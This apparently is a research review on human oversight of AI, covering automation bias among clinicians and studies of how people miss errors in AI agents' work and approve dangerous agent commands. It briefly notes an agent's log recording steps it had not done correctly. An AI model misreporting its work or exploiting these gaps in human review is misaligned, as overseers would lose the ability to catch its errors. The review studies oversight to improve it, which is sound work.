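People who use AI agents often work under the conditions that produced complacency in the 1993 experiments. The agent is usually right, and its user does something else while it runs. We can reasonably expect the same effect, but we can't infer its size from a cockpit simulation. The uneven performance of language models might keep users more alert, as varying reliability did in those experiments, but only if users notice the failures.

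Fluent writing may also lead people to check less, though the evidence for this is more speculative. A language model can give a wrong answer in confident prose, whereas a gauge only displays a reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such prose makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Reviewing finished work also differs from watching gauges because nobody has to catch an error in a spreadsheet within ten seconds. The results on vigilance therefore apply better to people who supervise an agent live than to people who read its work afterwards. But Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong. Someone reviewing an agent's code or its summary of a contract may have no such reliable reference, and a proper check could take more than five minutes.

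Agents' work also consists of many steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. If a five-minute check has a 50% chance of finding an error, checking one step saves time on average only when a missed error would waste more than 1,000 minutes. Checking the whole task saves time when a missed error would waste more than about 25 minutes. But five minutes is a short time to review 50 steps, and if the reviewer has only a 5% chance of finding the error, that threshold rises to about 250 minutes.

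## How often do professionals accept AI advice that is wrong?

Expertise and time to review don't always protect professionals from bad AI advice. In three experiments in which researchers supplied wrong or biased AI advice, clinicians' average accuracy fell by 11 to 60 percentage points. The range is wide because the experiments used different tasks and baselines. Two compared wrong advice with right advice, and one compared it with no advice.

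### Radiologists and an AI that did not exist

Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the scale for recording how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

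| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is an average of the other two, weighted to reflect that 28 of the 40 suggestions were right. A radiologist who copied every suggestion from the supposed AI would have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists scored about a point higher than that, and the others scored lower.

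These figures give only an upper limit on how often radiologists accepted wrong advice, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong category. Very experienced radiologists followed at most 54.5% of the wrong suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms may also have been hard to rate even without advice.

Nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than in systems that hospitals use, so the radiologists may have been more wary. But no patient depended on their answers, so they may also have tried less hard. A simulated system's mistakes may be more or less plausible than a real system's. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in a screening clinic.

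Radiologists can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that the same review describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and its test set contained an unusually large share of AI errors.

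In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. Hospitals already face this risk when doctors ask for second opinions, but an AI system can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

### Doctors who had learned to look for errors

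Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of language models would still follow bad answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial, later published in NEJM AI, had 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan. They had all taken a 20-hour course like the one in the earlier Lahore trial. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half of the doctors saw unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

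Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was larger for the diagnosis they ranked first, which was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference there was 18.3 points (confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

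The loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. If participants lost points only on the three flawed cases, an average loss of 14 points over all six cases means an average loss of 28 points on those three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% lost nothing, those who consulted it lost an average of about 40 points on the flawed cases.

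The scoring may have somewhat exaggerated the effect. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration record, describes a rubric designed specifically to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information, and this rubric may have penalised that fault more than an ordinary examination would. But the graders didn't know which group each doctor was in, and the rubric can't easily account for the higher share of wrong first-choice diagnoses.

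A more important question is what the 14 points measure. They are a loss against error-free advice, and it would be easy to mistake them for a loss against working without AI. Let *G* be a doctor's accuracy with good advice, *N* her accuracy with no advice and *W* her accuracy with wrong advice. The trial measured *G* − *W*, which has two parts:

*G* − *W* = (*G* − *N*) + (*N* − *W*).

The first part is a benefit she missed because the advice was bad. Only the second part is harm she would have avoided by switching the AI off. The trial can't separate the two parts because no group worked without AI.

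Most of the loss could be the missed benefit of good advice. In the Lahore trial, access to a language model raised doctors' scores by 27.5 points. If good advice would have helped as much on the three flawed cases here, doctors who received wrong advice scored almost the same as they would have without a model. The two trials differ too much for this to be more than an illustration, but it shows how much the interpretation of the loss depends on the missing comparison group, doctors without a model. Like the Lahore trial, this one also had no untrained doctors, so it shows that the course doesn't prevent the problem, but not whether the course reduces it.

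### Wrong advice against no advice

A study by Jabbour and colleagues did measure what clinicians could do by themselves. They got 73.0% of diagnoses right without AI, McKnight's Senior Living reports. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. The gap between the two models was therefore 14.2 points, and about four-fifths of it was harm compared with having no AI at all. (The split is approximate, because a standard model also makes some errors and a biased one may still be right in many cases.)

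Showing clinicians an explanation of the biased model's predictions hardly improved their accuracy. It was 63.9% with explanations and 61.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI".

In another simulated study, with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice also reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*). The study reported that right advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. With a tenfold increase in odds, someone with an even chance of being right alone would be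 right about 91% of the time.

Pooled evidence from older systems suggests less harm. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, covering tasks such as reading electrocardiograms, found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, a clinician who is wrong 27% of the time alone would be wrong 34% of the time with faulty support. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had the same 27% error rate at baseline and were wrong 38% of the time with the biased model.

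### Pathologists with a working system

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI, so its mistakes were the kind a real system makes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time seeing the AI's predictions. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and often well off on the rest, partly because most of them came from collections it had not trained on.

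When the experts had as much time as they wanted, their estimates of the percentage of tumour cells were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points alone and 11.7 with the AI. But laboratories also need a yes-or-no answer, because direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold after being on the other side two weeks earlier. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. These switches did more harm than good even though the average estimate improved, because a small error near 25% can change the yes-or-no answer when a much larger one at 70% would not.

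Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 judgements and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. This rate is useful for measuring how many new errors an AI introduces, but it understates how often experts give in to wrong advice, because the 560 include every judgement in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the expert had initially been right and the AI wrong in 100 of the judgements, for example, the experts would have given in 38% of the time. With 200 such judgements, the rate would be 19%.

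The experts would also have reversed some judgements without any AI. A pathologist who puts a sample at 24% one day may put it at 26% two weeks later. A further round without the AI would have shown how many of the 38 harmful and 29 helpful switches were due to ordinary inconsistency.

The experiment also tested time pressure, which an editorial on Jabbour's study had suggested would make automation bias worse. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts made 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Experts also gave the AI's prediction slightly more weight with the countdown (0.54 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). More experienced experts gave it less weight. Those who felt more confident while using the AI gave it more, so a reviewer's confidence in her approval may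 be a poor sign that she has checked the work herself.

### Experts doing their own jobs

Some researchers think automation bias is partly a product of artificial experiments. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine had found automation bias and four had not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two had given people with relevant expertise tasks that weren't part of their work. When experts did tasks that matched their jobs, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four others found none.

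The proposed explanation is that people paid by the task want to finish quickly, whereas professionals testing a tool for their own work have a reason to look carefully. This is plausible, and a good reason not to apply results from online workers to hospital doctors. But the survey is a rough tally. Its breakdown adds up to ten studies with bias, not nine, and the count does not account for the size of each study, which matters because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

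The medical experiments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that familiar work protects professionals from accepting wrong advice. Dratsch's radiologists were rating mammograms, and Qazi's doctors were diagnosing patients, though only on paper. But nobody would suffer if they were wrong, and Ziadeh and Knoche consider such consequences important. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so evidence from hospitals has to be less direct.

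The most substantial evidence of that kind comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In this randomised trial at two hospitals in western China, 2,069 patients saw 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot called PreA, which took their history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds before the patient came in. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot by themselves than for those who hadn't used it.

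Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, on doctors' notes from patients with and without a PreA report. It did barely better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart. The doctors also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments for both groups of patients. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

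That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had doctors read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from copying it directly into their notes. A doctor who accepted the chatbot's diagnosis would have had to write it in her own words, and a classifier that sorts notes by their overall pattern could easily miss that. Accepting a wrong diagnosis in one consultation in 20 would hardly change her notes as a whole.

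Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence doctors. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature. The doctors' notes agreed with PreA on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the doctor recorded no diagnosis, so when doctors recorded one, it matched PreA's at least 92% of the time. They may have agreed because both were right, and without planted errors or an independent check of each diagnosis, we can't tell how often doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis from PreA. The trial is better evidence that AI reports needn't visibly change how doctors practise than that doctors resist bad advice.

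Even highly trained doctors may have little chance to learn that a system is unreliable, because they see its advice one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. We don't know how many of those alerts doctors acted on.

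### Does using AI erode the skill that checking needs?

When the AI's suggestion was wrong in Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Deskilling could take away that advantage.

The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced such a system with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for other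 recorded differences.

This was an observational study, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned patients at random to the months before or after, and patients may differ from season to season. Once a clinic has AI, someone also decides which patients are examined without it. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the records show what guided those choices.

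Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, because they were used to a system that would alert them. A warning or a few weeks without AI might restore their attention, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Three months of data can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the decline continues.

Clinics may still have good reason to use the technology despite this study's result. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 points. If AI adds that much whenever it is on and lowers the rate by 6 points whenever it is off, a clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses AI in more than roughly 30% to 40% of procedures. For human oversight, though, the unassisted rate matters more, because when the AI misses an adenoma, the patient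 depends on what the doctor can see without its help.

The finding needs replication. *Augmentation or erosion?*, whose search ran until August 2026, found no other study that directly measured doctors' unassisted performance after routine use of AI. A stronger design would introduce the system at randomly chosen centres and have doctors at every centre work without it on randomly chosen days. Researchers could then compare unassisted detection between centres without bias from seasons or from which patients doctors chose to examine with AI.

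Trainees may face a different problem, which Liu and colleagues call never-skilling. A student who always asks a language model what could be causing a patient's sudden breathlessness may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. Studies have linked frequent reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking, especially early in medical careers. But these are correlations, and students who find clinical reasoning difficult may use AI more. Before-and-after comparisons like the Polish one would also miss the problem, because a trainee who never acquired a skill can't show a decline in it.

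## Do people find the errors in an AI agent's work?

In the small controlled studies published so far, people have missed roughly a third to three-fifths of the errors in AI agents' work, and they have often felt sure that the work was correct. Someone who checks an agent's work has to judge the result of many steps, most of which they didn't see, whereas the doctors and radiologists in the experiments on wrong advice judged one suggestion about one case.

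### What a finished answer leaves out

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent built by Microsoft. In the first, 12 people used the agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The agent had to look up the prices and calculate a single amount. In six attempts it couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. It also tended to assume that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have their own prices.

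Neither assumption is visible in the final amount. To find them, the family would have to read the agent's log, which records each step, page and summary, and most of a log has no bearing on the answer. In *HANSEL* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, the agents opened about five pages per task, and software identified only about two of those as the basis for the answer. Sometimes even the log isn't enough. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) points out that a biologist checking an agent's analysis of tissue may have to go back to the tissue images.

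Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. They want people to assess agents while the agents run. Researchers have now tested both reviewing outputs and checking agents during a run, but they have studied reviewing outputs more closely.

### Defects that pass the tests

The most detailed study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people, most of them self-described intermediate Python programmers. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function for software that manages classes and memberships. Participants had to hand in the function once it passed some automatic tests and they were satisfied with it.

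The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, its code was correct. In two, the code failed the tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

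Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for the hardest defect to 9 in 12 for the easiest, so the overall rate depends as much on which defects the researchers chose as on the programmers. The hardest defect was a wrong comparison sign, which merged two classes if the first ended exactly when the second began.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three measures of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see her do to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as running a test or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether she found and fixed the defect. The three measures often gave different results, so a study that uses only perceived or behavioural oversight can easily overestimate how many defects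 people catch.

### Where the checks went wrong

One task was to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and left them out. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, her balance should have been zero, but the code calculated $50.

A participant could rerun the supplied example, or sensibly test a cancelled charge, and still miss the defect. To expose it, she had to test a charge together with an equal refund or read the code that handled refunds. She then had to recognise that $50 was the wrong answer, correct the code and test it again.

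Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task. The 43 tasks in which the defect survived break down as follows.

| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
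| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect, they did more than run the compulsory tests, but they usually did not ask what in particular could have gone wrong. One participant said of the test cases and the compulsory tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". A firm that recorded only whether its reviewers made an extra check would have counted 65 of the 71 functions as reviewed, though more than half of those still contained the defect.

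### Confidence, time and skill

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second half of the session, their confidence averaged 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they hadn't.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's checks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough when they caught the defect than when they missed it. People who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than people who rated themselves low. A reviewer might therefore notice when she has been less careful than usual, but her manager can't use these ratings to pick the most careful reviewer.

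Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time went on correcting the code and testing it again after they found the defect, so the difference doesn't show that spending longer would have caught the missed defects. Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62%, against 43% when they missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated typing as a sign of attention would therefore have rated them as less attentive when they caught the defect. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish catches from misses.

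Programmers with more skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern matches the one among the radiologists, where the most experienced were the hardest to mislead. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The less skilled programmers weren't correspondingly less confident, which is a problem because an agent lets them produce code they couldn't have written and can't fully evaluate.

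Participants improved during the session. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second round more of those checks produced a result that showed the defect (20, up from 15). Participants also recognised more of these results, 19 of 20 compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

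Between the rounds, the researchers had shown participants how well their first three solutions had done. This feedback may have taught them what to look for, which would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that people and AI did better together in studies that gave feedback. Practice with the software may have helped too. Participants may also have realised that the researchers were planting errors. One said that failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". This explanation is less encouraging, because people would find it much harder to stay suspicious in a job where most of the agent's work is fine.

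### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Overall, Dissanayake and colleagues found that a visible failure did not make people check an agent's next piece of work more closely. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the round's visible failure and 40% of those that came after. An effect had seemed possible because, in the 1993 flight-simulator experiments, people monitored software more closely when its reliability varied.

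However, the timing seemed to matter. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly restores people's attention and that one success is enough to undo the effect.

The paper calls this evidence suggestive, but it may be weaker than that, because the 11 tasks came from only six people and the counts are slightly inconsistent. The two groups' catches, 12 and 1, add up to 13, but the overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the six people made the missing catch, they caught 2 of 11, and the difference between the groups might no longer be statistically significant.

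The explanation also doesn't easily account for the size of the fall. If attention rises after a failure and then fades, it should return to about where it was before, which in this study means catching about 39% of defects. A rate of 9% would mean that people are much less careful after a failure followed by a success than they were to begin with. This is possible, because somebody who has just fixed a problem may feel that the worst is over. Harder defects don't seem to explain the difference, since it remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but chance could explain it because the study had six people.

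### Better displays of the agent's log

If people miss errors because logs are long, a clearer display might help. The three Microsoft studies were an attempt to design one.

In the first study, employees of a large technology firm had the agent order a pizza, collect every tuna appetiser recipe from a website and work out the saving on aquarium passes, all at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve important actions. Among completed attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

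Those figures cover only uncorrected errors, so they don't show how many others people caught. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also describe how some errors remained. Of the six people whose agent had estimated the youth price, three noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, though the cart had only two of them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway.

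The second study tested three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking could reflect which tasks were easier to check.

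Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. "I could follow a similar process as it did", one wrote. But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still get one step wrong, such as opening the right page on the right website but reading the price for the wrong day. A flowchart emphasizes the sound plan and leaves out the detail that would reveal the mistake.

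For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and its screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the ordinary log for the other four. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they averaged 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log (*g* = −0.65). Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the log (*g* = 0.18). When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 against 3.6 (*g* = 0.85). Of these three effects, only the last has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly (0.01 to 1.88).

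*HANSEL* reports a very similar result for a different display. Its software picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live web pages with the relevant passages highlighted. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them wrong, and could correct any answer before submitting it. They reached correct answers in an average of 130 seconds with the software and 168 with ordinary links and a log. The table compares the two studies. (The counts for Microsoft's agent follow from the published percentages and average ratings.)

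| Display | Right outcome when the agent was wrong | Right outcome when the agent was right | Average confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent, ordinary log | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft's agent, new display | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 4.6 |
| Links and a log | 17 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 4.8 |
| Live pages with highlights | 19 of 28 | 27 of 28 | 6.1 |

People using the new displays were faster and more confident, but they caught almost exactly as many errors as before. These studies are too small to rule out a real improvement. Even if we treat the judgements as independent, although each person made several, 13 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. A display that raised the true rate from 54% to 74% could easily have shown no gain.

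People also seem to have rejected fewer right answers with the new displays, which could turn out to be the larger benefit. In the formula for the clerk's review, checking reduces errors only if the agent's error rate *e* is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of right answers she spoils. Participants with links and a log corrected 61% of wrong answers and spoiled 11% of right ones, so their checking would help only with an agent that is wrong more than 15% of the time. Participants with highlighted live pages corrected 68% and spoiled 4%, which lowers the threshold to 5%. The difference in *f* comes from three spoiled answers against one, so it's only a reason to measure *f* in a larger study.

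The rise in confidence is less clearly a benefit. Some participants in *HANSEL* checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were correct. The Microsoft display showed a green tick for each requirement recorded as complete in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong.

### Supervising the plan and the steps

A person who gets involved earlier could stop an error before it reaches the final answer. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online, many more than in the other studies of agents. An agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit-card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action before it took effect, some could do both and some could do neither.

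Three of the six plans were flawed. In a task with two currency transactions, the plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Among people who couldn't edit this plan, only 11% to 20% doubted that it would produce the right result. However, the plan broke a rule of this particular software, and a person who read it as ordinary English might have seen nothing wrong.

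People in the study by He and colleagues also trusted the other two flawed plans, but this is weaker evidence of misplaced trust. The agent completed the credit-card task correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs despite its flawed plan, so people who expected it to succeed were usually right.

When people edited the agent's plans, the success rate rose from zero to about 12% on the currency task, but it fell from about 92% to 78% on a task that involved setting alarms, where the original plan was perfect. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025. A current agent would write fewer flawed plans, so people would have fewer plans to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

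Correcting individual actions helped most when the agent planned a trip to Japan. The agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and the success rate rose from about 5% to 22% when people could intervene. But across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly improved the success rate, and both made the work more demanding.

People did better in an experiment with manipulative websites. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight online tasks by themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing eight others. They could stop a recording if they disagreed with what the agent did. Each website used a design meant to steer people into something they might not want, such as an already ticked box to share their data. On 10 of the 16 websites, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising Operator than when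 doing the task themselves. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two.

Operator was responsible for much of the success, since it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five are the best test of the supervisors, who avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, depending on the website, compared with between 20% and 46% for people working alone. Supervisors did better on four of the five, so a question at the right moment may help. But supervising narrowed people's attention to the path the agent took and made them less aware of the manipulation. The individual percentages are very rough because each condition had about a dozen people or fewer per website.

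### Would people do better in their own jobs?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial tasks. The criticism is fair, but the artificial features don't all bias the results in the same direction.

The samples are small, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a larger study of a simpler task suggests that people do miss many errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's result meets some condition. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing, and they were about equally confident in both cases. AI-written explanations gave no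 overall benefit, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

Each participant judged ten assertions rather than a finished piece of an agent's work, so the rates don't apply directly to reviewing such work. The study is still more realistic in one respect than the one by Dissanayake and colleagues, because it used mistakes that language models had actually made. The wrong answers in the two studies of log displays also came from real agent runs. So the concern that planted errors may be unusually easy or hard to see applies mainly to the programming tasks with silent defects.

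These studies may overestimate how many errors people would catch at work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Errors were far more common in the studies than they would be in a useful agent's work. Half of the answers or assertions were wrong in several studies, and a third of the programming tasks had a silent defect. Participants also knew that somebody was watching them, and those using *HANSEL* were explicitly told to submit correct answers.

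Low stakes may have had the opposite effect, making participants check less. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more. Regular AI users whom the researchers interviewed beforehand also said that they checked more when the stakes were higher. But they described checking less when they were in a hurry or once an agent had done well for a while, so it isn't clear that they would check more on an ordinary working day than participants did in the study.

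What people are asked to do with an AI's work may also affect whether they find its errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants gave feedback on plans and drafts written by AI, and they were right more often about tasks that contained errors than about tasks that didn't. Kaufman and colleagues found the reverse. People may be more inclined to look for faults when they expect to comment on a draft than when they expect to hand in a finished function, since they may then be looking for reasons to stop checking.

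Unfamiliar code probably made errors harder to find in the programming study. A developer who has worked on a billing system for three years knows that refunds cause trouble and would test one early. But the participants also had a complete list of requirements on the screen and only one short function to check, which probably made the task easier. In ordinary work, some requirements may be known only to the customer, and an agent may change 20 files at once.

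## How do users supervise agents in everyday use?

People who use AI agents to write software approve almost everything the agents ask to do, and many turn off approval requests as they gain experience. They also often interrupt and correct their agents. Most of the evidence comes from logs of real work, on a far larger scale than any experiment, but the logs seldom show whether an approved action was bad.

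### What an approval rate can't show

In its original default setting, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time develop approval fatigue, paying less attention to what they approve.

This figure, like the accounts clerk's override rate, is consistent with both careful checking and no checking. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all 10, along with 60 harmless requests she would rather handle differently, and approves 930. Someone who refuses 7% of requests at random, without reading them, also approves 930 but stops only 0.7 of the harmful ones on average. A reviewer who refused only the 10 harmful requests would make no mistakes and approve 99%.

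Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *G* the share of harmless requests that the user approves, and *B* the share of harmful ones that she approves. Her overall approval rate is

(1 − *h*)*G* + *hB*.

If 1% of requests are harmful, a user who goes from stopping every harmful request to stopping none raises her overall approval rate by only one percentage point. The rate that matters for safety is *B*, the approval rate for harmful requests.

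Anthropic has since estimated *B* in an experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, so *B* was about 86%.

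According to the same announcement, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. Refusing 3% of requests at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. If the testers approved ordinary requests about as often as users do, they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones better than chance, but still poorly. The programmers who fixed 39% of silent defects in the laboratory did much better, perhaps because they were judging one finished function at a time rather than a long run of requests.

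Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also worked in a test environment, where losing a file wouldn't have harmed them. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and users might miss subtler ones even more often.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. Unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, the drop could also reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly get through more requests.

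Users seem to look harder at plans. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and a developer who rejects a plan has probably read at least some of it. She may just want a different approach, though, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people find.

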